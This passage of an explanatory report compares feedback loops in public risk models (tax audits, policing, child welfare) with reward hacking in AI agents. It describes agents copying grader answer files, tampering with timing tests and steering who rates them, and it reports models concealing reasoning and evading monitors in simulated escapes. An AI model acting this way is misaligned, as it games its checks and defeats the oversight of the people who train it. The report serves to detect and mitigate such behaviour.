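| Adaptive sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0 points | 37.6% |
| Fully random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 points | 53.1% |

The greedy method found as much money as any other, so an agency that tracked only revenue would have seen nothing wrong. The method's estimates also varied little from run to run, although they were off by a sixth on average.

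Adaptive sampling sorts returns into bands by predicted risk and draws more often from the riskier bands, but it gives every return a known chance of selection. Suppose 100 risky returns each hide $5,000 and 900 others each hide $100, so the true average is $590. An agency audits 50 of the risky returns and 9 of the others. The plain average of those audits is about $4,250. If each audited risky return counts as 2 returns and each of the other audited returns counts as 100, the estimate is $590.

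Because of the weighting, a single result can change the estimate a lot. If $10,000 had been hidden in one of those nine ordinary returns, the estimate would have risen by $990. This is why adaptive sampling's estimates varied so much between runs, even though their average error was almost zero.

Examiners in random audits also miss a great deal, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. The IRS adjusts for this statistically, which raises its estimate of individuals' underreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Comparisons between groups remain sound only if examiners miss similar amounts in each. Elzayn and colleagues expect little distortion among low-paid claimants, because the known inaccuracies are concentrated among the highest earners.

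The results are also slow to arrive: the IRS published its estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022. Random audits take up staff time and burden honest people, so they are an easy target for cuts. Henderson and colleagues reported in 2022 that the number of random audits was already falling. *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (The Fiscal Times, 2026) reports that in the 2025 fiscal year the IRS lost about 27 per cent of its audit and collection staff and started about 30 per cent fewer audits of individuals, though those figures cover audits of every kind.

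Random checks also work on trained agents. A developer can have someone inspect a random sample of runs in full, and a complete log makes this much easier than auditing a household. However, a small sample can miss rare behaviour. Thaman found exploits in 0.6 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's runs, and at that rate a random sample of 100 runs would more often than not contain no exploits.

### Surveys and hospital records

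An audit requires an official who can establish the truth by inspection, so it can't be used to count last month's burglaries on a street. A victim survey, like the one used in the Bogotá study, asks a sample of residents about crimes committed against them, including those they never reported. Victim surveys miss drug dealing, which has no victim to ask, so the Oakland study relied on a health survey. For child welfare, researchers have used hospital records of injuries.

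*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) repeats a warning from social science that a second measure may have the same limitations as the first. For example, if doctors suspect abuse more readily in poor families, their notes of suspected abuse could repeat a bias in the agency's files, so a count of broken bones would be a safer second measure.

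A single comparison with an outside measure reveals a bad proxy but not a feedback loop. Oakland's health survey showed that the drug records were lopsided in 2011, but it did not show whether software would have made them more lopsided. To detect a loop, someone has to repeat the comparison after each retraining, see whether the gap widens, and rule out other reasons for the change.

### Varying who sees a score

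Even repeated surveys would miss the loop in the jobseeker example. It would show up only in a comparison with similar people who had no forecast. The trials in Larimer and Northampton counties created such a comparison group, and a software fault in Allegheny accidentally created a rough substitute.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose running the experiment before an agency deploys a model. Researchers assign each case a prediction of yes or no by the toss of a coin, wait for the outcomes, and test whether the two groups differ. The coin breaks the usual link between a person's circumstances and their forecast, so a difference beyond chance must come from the prediction. In the simplest case, the number of people needed in each group is

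N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

where s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates, d is the difference between them, and 3.84 is the threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level.

If a prediction raised foster-care placements from 38 to 45 per cent, a test with about 380 children in each group would miss the effect about half the time, because the measured difference would, on average, only just reach the significance threshold. A reasonably reliable test would need roughly twice as many children. Small effects on rare outcomes are much harder to find. Detecting a rise from 2 to 2.3 per cent even half the time would require about 18,000 children in each group, and the whole Larimer trial had 4,681.

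Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that such experiments may be expensive or unethical. Giving caseworkers random predictions would mean telling them that some children in danger were safe. Hiding genuine scores at random, as the two counties did, avoids this. Gower-Winter and Krempl's test also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in the same way. If high scores led to more placements in some families and fewer in others, the two effects could cancel out.

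A null result may also simply mean that staff ignored the tool. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot that randomised caseworkers' access to a tool recommending employment programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations.

Once an agency knows that a model affects its data, it may want to know how strongly. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) derive confidence intervals for a model that analysts keep retraining. Their method needs data from slightly different versions of the model running at the same time. It assumes that the loop exists and that retraining converges, so it cannot serve as a first test for a loop.

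Controlled variation is easier with trained agents and raises few ethical problems. A developer can run the same agent hundreds of times with the grader's answer file in the folder and hundreds of times without it. If the score falls when the file is missing, the agent was probably using it. Vaid used this approach to trace much of the cheating in teams to one sentence in their instructions.

### A cut-off in Wisconsin

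Agencies sometimes create a comparison group by setting a cutoff. Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012 to estimate each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. The system turns the estimate into a label of low, moderate or high risk, and the state recommends that schools attend to high-risk pupils first.

A pupil whose estimated chance of graduating on time is just under 75.5 per cent gets the high-risk label, while one just over that line gets the moderate-risk label. These pupils are otherwise nearly alike, so a jump in graduation at the line is probably an effect of the label. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, looked for such a jump among 1,888 pupils close to the line. They estimate that the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent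 confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. For the step from low to moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, and the interval again included zero.

*Social Prediction*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the institute of one of the researchers, says the system "showed no effect". That is too strong, because the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of ten points. A gain of five points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

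Accuracy could not show whether the warnings helped pupils. Nearly 97 per cent of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70 per cent of high-risk pupils, but this gap could appear with or without an effect. The scores also consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating, by more than the warnings could explain. White pupils with scores of about 35 per cent graduated about 80 per cent of the time, and the label could account for only five points of that 45-point error.

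Wisconsin could also have had a real retraining loop, because the state refits its models every year on the five most recent groups of pupils whose graduation results it knows. The 2020–21 model for eighth-graders was trained on the groups of 2011–12 to 2015–16. The available scores begin in 2013–14, so at least three of the five groups had already received forecasts. If the high-risk label helped some of those pupils, the new model would have underestimated the risk for similar pupils who got no help. Nobody has measured this effect, and it was probably small, since only about 11 per cent of pupils get the label each year.

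The cut-off test has two limits. It covers only pupils near the line, so it gives little evidence about those with very low scores. And if counsellors make time for high-risk pupils by spending less with moderate-risk ones, part of the jump at the cut-off comes from the moderate-risk pupils losing help. A trial that randomises whole schools avoids the second problem. Perdomo and colleagues describe one with 73 schools and roughly 38,000 pupils, in which schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence after a year but no detectable change in suspensions or low grades.

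Cut-off tests and similar methods require the agency to store every forecast as staff saw it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that no one can estimate the forecast's effect without that record. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the stored forecast as an input to a model of the outcome, alongside the facts about the person.

### Logging the proxy beside the true reward

Developers can detect reward hacking as it happens if they record the true reward during training but don't train on it. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The model was trained on a proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of its answer. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none.

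Over about 15,000 scored responses, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. On 320 new questions, the share of correct answers fell from 50 to 7 per cent after training, almost entirely because the share given in the required form fell from 90 to 11 per cent. The proxy rewarded responses longer than the response limit allowed, so the answer line at the end was often cut off. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer.

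The logged true reward barely changed during this collapse. Before training, the model answered 50 per cent of questions correctly and 40 per cent incorrectly, for an average reward of 0.10. Afterwards it answered about 7 per cent correctly and about 4 per cent incorrectly, for an average of 0.03. A model that guesses and a model that stays silent both score close to zero on this measure. The log therefore showed that the proxy's rise had brought no benefit, but not how much the model had lost, which is why the true measure needs as much thought as the proxy.

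Agencies can use the same method by plotting a model's measured accuracy against an outside measure over the years. This could be useful because, in Larimer County's trial, injuries fell while the agency's own count of new reports hardly moved. It is hard in practice because outside measures arrive slowly. Sahoo and Shenk collected their 15,000 pairs of scores in about four hours, but the IRS waits years for one estimate, and Oakland had a single set of survey figures.

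### Hidden tests and second opinions

In the SpecBench programming study, Zhao and colleagues compared agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests. Each task came with a finished program that passed both sets, so a low score on the hidden tests could not mean that they were impossible. Giving agents more attempts did not close the gap between the scores, and in the worst runs the gap often grew.

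Builders of risk models hold back some of their data for testing, but this does not detect a feedback loop. If developers split Rotterdam's fraud files at random, both halves would contain the same shortage of young people and the same excess of fraud. A model would do well on the held-back half because that half had the same faults. SpecBench's hidden tests work because people wrote them from the specification instead of collecting them from what earlier agents had produced. For a public agency, the nearest equivalent is a random audit, in which investigators thoroughly examine cases picked at random.

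Developers also use language models to judge other models' work. Vaid's AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, so a judge can catch cheats that a faulty test misses. But a check that examines only the text can pass answers that merely look right. Sahoo and Shenk wrote a program to test whether legal citations looked genuine, and every case name they extracted from the trained model's answers passed. They would have needed a legal database to find out whether the cases existed.

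The public-sector counterpart is a second official who rereads the file. In Amsterdam, experts rechecked the welfare applications that the model had flagged. This exposed needless flags but could not reveal cases the model had missed. A second reader also sees only what is in the file, which earlier investigations may have shaped.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another model can read it for signs of a plan to cheat. This can distinguish cheating from poor programming, either of which might cause a gap between visible and hidden scores in SpecBench. When Thaman's agent wrote that it could change the number of repetitions in a timing test, there was little doubt that it was cheating.

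Monitoring a model's visible reasoning is becoming less useful. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. For example, when researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

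A conventional risk model has no such text. Journalists with a copy of Rotterdam's model could trace every test in its decision trees, but the tests could not show whether earlier versions of the model had helped produce the high scores it gave young people.

### Do only outside measures carry over?

Random audits, surveys, parallel logs and hidden tests all compare the proxy with a record that the system's own decisions did not produce. This fits the claim that a method works on both failures only if it rests on an outside measure. It does not establish the further claim that methods which look for intent fail on public systems because a risk model has no reasoning to read.

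Controlled experiments can show, without an outside measure, whether a system's output or something in its surroundings changes the result. The Northampton trial used the county's own placement records to show that scores changed placements. An experiment on an agent can compare its ordinary score with and without an answer file. But judging whether the change is good takes an outside measure, such as Larimer's hospital records.

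Recording where each label came from is another exception. Thaman found shortcuts by logging every command and file that an agent used. An agency can keep a similar log by marking each case in its training data as a tip-off, a random check or a selection by the model. The log would show how much of the training data came from the model's own selections, though it wouldn't measure a loop's effect.

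The second half of the claim is roughly right, but for the wrong reason. Reading a model's reasoning fails to detect feedback loops because a loop can form without a plan, whether or not the model can explain itself. Suppose a police force used a language model to plan patrols, and the model wrote, "The east side has the most recorded offences, so send the patrol there." A monitor would find nothing dishonest in that sentence, but the loop would still form.

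Investigators can, however, look for evidence of what people planned. PredPol's emails about drug crime showed how the company promoted its product, and transcripts of caseworkers' discussions showed why they disregarded some scores. If officials chose a model because it produced flattering figures, the evidence would be in their correspondence, not in the software.

### Who is allowed to look

Outsiders can do little with these methods without access. GAO examined the IRS's technical documents and audit data and interviewed its officials. It found that the IRS had begun a pilot in which AI models help choose returns for the random audit programme, but had not finished documenting the models' key components and technical specifications. That documentation matters because weighting the results correctly requires knowing each return's chance of selection.

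The IRS agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations, but it may not act on them. It had 238 GAO recommendations outstanding in June 2026, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). Among those still open was a January 2024 request that the IRS evaluate whether its models for selecting wealthy people's returns work well.

Elzayn and colleagues, some of whom were government employees, obtained confidential tax records by working with the government. The Treasury reviewed their results before publication to protect taxpayer data and audit methods. Journalists usually get less access. For example, nearly every police department refused The Markup's request for records of how officers had responded to forecasts.

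AI companies have recently let some outside evaluators work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that would work inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

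GAO works for Congress, while these evaluators depend on agreements with the companies they examine. However, the evaluators may get more access to the system. With enough access to an agent, an evaluator can test for reward hacking directly by rerunning a task, removing a shortcut and reading the full log.

An auditor with the same access to a risk model would learn much less about a feedback loop. Lighthouse Reports had Rotterdam's code and finished model but not the fraud labels, and the ACLU had the weights of Allegheny's third version but not its training data. Even with the missing data, they would have needed to know which cases earlier versions had selected, what forecasts staff had seen, and what happened in some cases that the model did not choose. If an agency never checked cases at random and did not keep its old forecasts, even an auditor with full access could not get those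 records, because they would not exist.

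## Methods of preventing the two failures, and which carry over

An agency that has recorded how it chose its cases can detect a feedback loop and correct the data before it retrains the model. Ensign and colleagues, who modelled patrols as draws from an urn, worked out how to make this correction for police records.

### Discarding records from heavily patrolled areas

In the urn model, an officer goes to area A with probability x, which is A's share of the recorded crime, and otherwise goes to area B. Each visit finds crime at the area's true rate, λ_A or λ_B. New records therefore arrive in the ratio

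x · λ_A : (1 − x) · λ_B

when the right ratio would be λ_A : λ_B. To fix this, Ensign and colleagues draw a second ball from the urn whenever the officer finds a crime, and add the crime to the data only if the second ball belongs to the other area. A crime found in A then gets in with probability 1 − x, and a crime found in B with probability x. The ratio becomes

x · λ_A · (1 − x) : (1 − x) · λ_B · x

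Both sides contain x(1 − x), which cancels and leaves λ_A : λ_B. The urn's contents now move towards the true ratio of crime, whatever the starting mix.

The police discard an incident from the training data with the same probability that they sent an officer to that area. Suppose they make 900 visits to A and 100 to B, and every visit has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime. They find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If they discard 90 per cent of the crimes from A and 10 per cent of those from B, 9 remain from each area, which correctly reflects the equal rates. The incidents stay in the police files, but the model loses 82 of its 100 training examples.

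Weighting avoids that waste. If each crime in A counts as 1/0.9 and each crime in B as 1/0.1, both areas get a total of 100. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which statisticians have used since 1952 for surveys that sample some people more often than others. As with the weighted tax audits, the drawback is noise, since one chance find in B now counts as ten crimes.

Calls from residents need no correction, because they don't depend on where the officer went. If the police thin out only the discovered incidents, with weights w_d and w_r on discovered and reported incidents as before, the average daily additions are

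for A: λ_A · (w_d · x(1 − x) + w_r)

for B: λ_B · (w_d · x(1 − x) + w_r)

and the ratio is again correct. Ensign and colleagues also give extra weight to reports from the area that had no patrol.

In simulations with Oakland's drug data, the uncorrected urn model sent every patrol to the area with the most records. With the correction, the patrol shares settled near the right values of 56.7 and 61.0 per cent, whether or not the data included residents' reports. The same correction works on PredPol without access to its code, because the police only have to change the data they feed into it. Over 300 simulated years, PredPol's corrected forecasts fluctuated noisily around the right shares.

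### What the correction assumes

The correction works only if officers visit every area at least sometimes. If commanders always send patrols to the top-ranked areas, the probability of a visit is 1 in those areas and 0 elsewhere. The police would then discard everything they found and learn nothing about the rest of the city.

Recovery with the filter can also be slow. In the pairing with the randomly chosen area, the first area started with 609 of the 616 records. At that point, only about one new incident every 15 days would pass the filter. The simulated urn could recover within 1,000 days partly because old records gradually dropped out. A police force that trained on all its old records would take much longer to recover.

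The police must also know the real probability of a visit. If officers go to a busy corner on their own initiative, the forecast understates how often they were there and the filter removes too little. They must also find crime equally well everywhere. A patrol will see a larger share of drug dealing where it happens on the street than where it happens indoors, and the correction would preserve that difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discovered or reported incidents don't track the true crime rate, as happened with residents' reports in Bogotá.

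Within those limits, the method suits any agency whose labels are missing because of its own choices. Rotterdam could have weighted its fraud files if it had recorded each person's chance of selection. The method could not have helped Northampton County, where showing supervisors a score raised the number of foster-care placements. There the outcomes themselves had changed, and the county had recorded every placement, so there were no missing cases to compensate for.

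### Trying the correction on a trained agent

Reward hacking seldom involves missing labels. The boat-racing game accurately counted every target the boat hit in the lagoon. A designer could discard points from places the boat visits often, which might make it leave the lagoon, but this would reward visiting unfamiliar places rather than finishing the race.

The customer-service agent that sent fewer rating links to angry customers is an exception. Suppose it serves 100 friendly customers, who would all rate it 4.5, and 100 angry ones, who would all rate it 2. It sends the link to every friendly customer but to only 20 of the angry ones. If everyone with a link responds, the average rating is about 4.1. Counting each angry customer's rating five times brings the average down to 3.25, the same as if the agent had sent everyone the link.

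So the correction carries over when an agent has tampered with who judges it, provided the developer has a log of which customers received the link and an independent record of who was angry. It fails if the agent learns never to send the link to angry customers, because those customers then leave no ratings to weight.

### Staying close to a base policy

The best-developed remedy for reward hacking instead limits how far the agent can move from behaviour people already understand. Laidlaw and colleagues train the agent to raise the proxy but subtract a penalty for straying from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving.

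The penalty depends on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which compares how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the new policy and under the base policy. The divergence is the average ratio of the new frequency to the base frequency, taken over everything the new policy does, minus 1. If an action makes up 1 per cent of the base policy's behaviour, doubling its frequency gives a divergence of about 0.01, and making it ten times as common gives about 0.82. The divergence is infinite if the agent takes an action that never occurs under the base policy.

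Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

G_true ≥ (1/r) × (G_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Here r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy. G_true and G_proxy are the agent's gains over the base policy, each in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. With a correlation of 0.8, the theorem guarantees a true improvement only if the agent that made the rare action ten times as common raises the proxy reward by more than 0.54 standard deviations, compared with more than 0.06 for the agent that only doubled it.

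There may be no policy that meets this condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will help. But if the right-hand side is above zero, the agent is doing better than the base policy. Developers who know r can estimate the right-hand side without seeing the true reward. An agent that can't reach a value above zero can keep the base policy and do no worse.

Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, but it compares only the actions chosen in each situation, and its measure, KL divergence, penalises rare behaviour less severely. Small changes in action can add up. In the insulin simulation, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by this measure, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. A penalty that also compares the situations the agent reaches would reflect the change in glucose.

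The table shows the median true reward over five training runs in the four realistic settings (higher is better). The last column gives the new penalty's gain over the base policy as a share of the gain from training an agent on the true reward.

| Setting | Base policy | Usual penalty | New penalty | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | 84% |
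| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | 11% |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | 86% |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | unknown |

Without a penalty, agents did far worse than the base policy in all four settings, so these are large improvements. But the results somewhat overstate how well both penalties work, because they come from whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way. The new penalty worked over a wider range of strengths than the usual one, which makes a bad choice less likely.

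The penalty can limit improvement. In the pandemic case, no version of it achieved more than about a fifth of the possible gain, perhaps because the best restrictions were very different from those of the base policy.

### When past practice is the base

The obvious base policy for a public agency is its staff's past practice. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police have always sent 80 per cent of patrols to one of them. A penalty for departing from that practice would stop a forecast from raising the share to 100 per cent. It would also discourage a move to an equal split, because the penalty depends only on the distance from past practice, so a change from 80 to 70 per cent incurs the same penalty as a change from 80 to 90.

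The guarantee would also be weak where the proxy was a poor guide from the start, as in Oakland. A police force would need an outside measure even to estimate the correlation.

A model can also introduce bias that was absent from past practice. In Amsterdam, a model trained on caseworkers' decisions was biased against non-Dutch applicants, although the caseworkers had shown no such bias. Keeping the model's pattern of selections close to the caseworkers' might have prevented this.

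Predictive models have a counterpart to the penalty, which Fybish and Susnjak call regularised retraining. It limits how far each retrained model can move from the last one. In the school example, where the forecast alternated between 30 and 0, moving only halfway towards the latest failure rate would bring it straight to 15, where it would stay. But in the jobseeker example, moving halfway would only delay the harm. The forecast would go from 0 to 5 to 8.75 and still end at 20, with long-term unemployment doubled.

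Keeping the forecast close to one made before the loop began works better. If analysts always set the jobseeker forecast halfway between the latest outcome and the original rate of 10 per cent, it settles at about 13.3 per cent, and 16.7 per cent of the group stay out of work. This reduces the harm, but the forecast is now visibly too low, so an agency that judges its models by accuracy would be tempted to stop using the original rate.

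### Short-sighted training

Some reward hacking takes several steps. An agent that has to write tests and then a program to pass them can earn more reward by writing easy tests. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed preventing this with "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Training adjusts each step using only its immediate reward, so writing easy tests gets no credit for the program's later success. An overseer looks ahead instead, and rewards steps that seem likely to be useful. The researchers tried the method on programming with tests, loan applications and a grid world, and concluded that it can reduce multi-step reward hacking.

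The method depends on an overseer who can recognise a good step before seeing its results. It also does not remove the incentive for a hack that earns reward immediately, such as copying answers from a grader's file.

Making a model short-sighted does little for the builders of a conventional risk model such as Rotterdam's, which is already short-sighted and can still create a feedback loop. Rotating learners between environments also does little for them, because it hides an incentive that these models don't have.

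The idea is more useful for officials who choose between models by their hit rates after deployment. If they compared the models on cases that none of the models had influenced, they would stop rewarding a model for its later effects.

### Repairing a reward or adding constraints

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that keeps the faulty proxy reward and adds a learned correction to it. The method trains an agent on the current reward, then shows people pairs of runs, one from that agent and one from a reference policy, and asks which they prefer. Training the correction mostly leaves the reward unchanged where the original proxy already matches these preferences, and mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour people disliked where it does not. The cycle then repeats with a new agent.

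In four simulated tasks, covering traffic, pandemics, insulin and tomato watering, this method matched or beat every alternative by the end, including the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues. It worked even with poor reference policies, such as one that watered only some of the tomato plants and one that was randomly initialised. However, the comparisons were simulated from the true reward, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have not shown how well the method works with real people. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward made the results worse.

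Agencies would struggle to make the comparison this method needs, although it would use past practice only as a contrast and would not require the system to stay close to it. Anyone watching the motorway can see that cars stuck on a slip road are a bad result, but nobody can tell from two patrol maps which crimes officers missed. If officials preferred the map that led to more recorded offences, they would be repeating the proxy. They could make a useful comparison with victim surveys or hospital records, but these take months or years to collect.

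Constraints are a simpler method. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a grid of 25 cells in which a robot could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The sensor used to train the robot couldn't distinguish between the two. The robot covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for ending an episode with undelivered dirt. A robot trained with this penalty covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches.

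The penalty was not solely responsible for the result, because the second robot, unlike the first, also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, and it trained for 300 more episodes. It also ended with a third patch picked up but not delivered, which the sensor counted as clean. Osei used a single layout. The method also required knowing both exploits in advance, which is a severe limit with coding agents because they keep finding new ones.

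Agencies can impose constraints too, such as a cap on the share of patrols that one district receives. A cap would stop a runaway loop before it sent every patrol to one district, but someone has to choose the limit. Officials can limit the worst outcome this way even when nobody knows the true distribution of crime.

Developers who can't remove every exploit sometimes tell a language model during training that a particular hack is allowed, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The model may still learn the hack, but developers hope that learning it as permitted behavior will keep the model from developing a general habit of breaking rules. The technique doesn't carry over to risk scores, because they don't follow instructions.

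### Reserving some checks for exploration

An agency can also assign part of its work without using the model. Ensign and colleagues note that an officer sent to a random area each day would learn the true crime rates. Few police forces would give up all targeting, but a force could send a tenth of its patrols to random areas.

How much this helps depends on what the model learns from. In the earlier example of two districts with crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, suppose that a tenth of patrols are random and the police still train the model on every discovered incident. The second district then gets about 68 per cent of patrols instead of the correct 52.4 per cent. If the police train it only on the random patrols, as the IRS does with its random audits, the forecast is correct, but it uses a tenth as many visits.

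Exploration has almost the opposite effect on a trained agent. Agents explore by trying random actions, and they keep whatever raises the proxy. Osei points out that the robot could hide dirt with one random action but needed a long chain of correct moves to deliver it. More exploration gives an agent more chances to find a hack, but it doesn't reveal the true reward.

In child welfare, the difficulty is mainly ethical. A random visit from an investigator can frighten a family and might lead to a removal that would not otherwise have happened. Randomly leaving families alone would be worse, because some of their children would be in danger. Fybish and Susnjak raise the same objection to "hold-out sets", in which a hospital withholds model-recommended care from some patients so that it can retrain the model on their outcomes.

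In milder versions, a county could randomise only among reports where its screeners are undecided, ask a second official to reread a random sample of dropped reports, or hide scores from staff at random, as Larimer and Northampton did. None of these would show what happens in families that nobody reports. If the label is still a removal, even a perfectly random set of visits would measure the agency's own decisions.

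### Changing the label and overriding the score

Choosing a better label addresses that problem directly. A police force can train its model on victims' reports and exclude offences that officers discover, which removes most of the loop. A child welfare agency could predict serious injuries from hospital records. Fybish and Susnjak also describe proposals to predict counterfactual outcomes, or what would have happened without the model. In the jobseeker example, the model would be trained to predict 10 per cent instead of the observed 20. This requires some jobseekers whose caseworkers saw no forecast, so it depends on the experiments and hold-out sets described above.

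Replacing the proxy is the technical remedy that carries over most easily, because the equivalent for a trained agent is a better reward. The CoastRunners boat would not have been rewarded for circling if its points had depended on progress around the course. But a new proxy can also fail. Victims' reports miss crime in districts where people don't trust the police, and nearly any reward that differs from the true one leaves some room for hacking.

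Human override is a limited safeguard. Allegheny's supervisors let most default investigations stand, and in the Dutch student grant checks, staff selection widened a gap that the risk profile had started. An override helps if the person knows something the score leaves out. For example, a reviewer could see that a coding agent's program merely stores the test answers, but a police officer looking at a map of recorded crime often has no information beyond those records.

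### Courts, appeals and withdrawal

Legal remedies don't require anyone to prove that a loop exists. The best-known case concerns SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to find people who might be committing welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that participating agencies could link 17 broad categories of personal data. An information bureau compared the data with a secret list of risk indicators and sent suspicious cases to the ministry.

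In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but objected that the law allowed the use of almost any personal data with too few safeguards. They also objected that nobody outside the government could check how the system worked, as even the court did not receive the risk model.

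The judges also noted that the authorities had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods, and warned that it could make links based on low income or an immigrant background. Such selection produces lopsided fraud records, but the judges did not address feedback. They saw no sign that SyRI was using data mining or deep learning, so the system may not have learned from its own results.

Secrecy therefore counted against the state, whereas in Rotterdam it had kept journalists from testing for a loop. But the ruling's direct effect was narrow. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI, which apparently had never found much fraud. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a similar system could survive in court if the state explained it better, though even a transparent system can have a feedback loop.

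People who receive a wrong decision can also appeal, if they know about it. The SyRI legislation did not require the authorities to tell people they had been flagged. Philip Alston, then the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, wrote that without transparency the rights to contest a decision and seek a remedy "are illusory".

Appeals could help repair training data if agencies corrected the label whenever someone won. But the corrections would be selective. Someone wrongly accused of fraud may appeal, while someone who got away with it won't, and neither will a child whose case a screener wrongly dropped. People with time, money or a lawyer are also more likely to appeal, so a model retrained on the results could become more accurate for them than for everyone else.

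Withdrawing a predictive tool does not remove the records it helped to create. If a police force drops its forecasting software and later trains another program on the same database, records from the old patrols will influence the new forecasts. By contrast, a developer who deletes the boat's policy can start again in an unchanged game. Starting again is harder with language models if their output is already in the next model's training data.

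### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming feedback loops. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and must deal with any loops that remain.

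The duty clearly covers a system that updates itself in use, but it is less clear whether it covers a fixed model that staff replace with a retrained version each year, as Rotterdam did. A loop can also mislead an agency without any retraining. Article 15 also requires developers to declare how accurate a system is, but a self-fulfilling forecast could produce a high accuracy figure.

Article 5 prohibits AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, but allows tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Because the ban concerns predictions about individuals, it appears not to cover software such as PredPol, which ranks places. The Act's list of high-risk law enforcement uses is also mostly about individuals, so a purely place-based forecast may not be subject to the Article 15 duty either,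 even though the theory of runaway loops was developed for that kind of tool.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the Article 15 duty for the listed high-risk uses, which include law enforcement and access to public benefits. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, the previous date according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. The regulation did not change the date of the ban on individual crime prediction, which has applied since 2 February 2025.

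Systems already in use by December 2027 generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. An agency could therefore run an existing risk model for more than three and a half years from now before the duty on feedback loops applied to it.

The amendments may make bias easier to measure in the meantime. They let organisations that use AI systems, not only those that build high-risk ones, process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. The auditors of the Dutch student grant checks had no such data on individuals. Bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documentation through the market regulator, which must request it from the developer or the agency where necessary.

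Police data are likely to remain the hardest to get. Developers of high-risk systems must monitor them after release, partly to catch problems in systems that keep learning. But according to a recital of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement authorities. If that includes records of where officers went, developers will lack the figures they need to apply Ensign and colleagues' correction.
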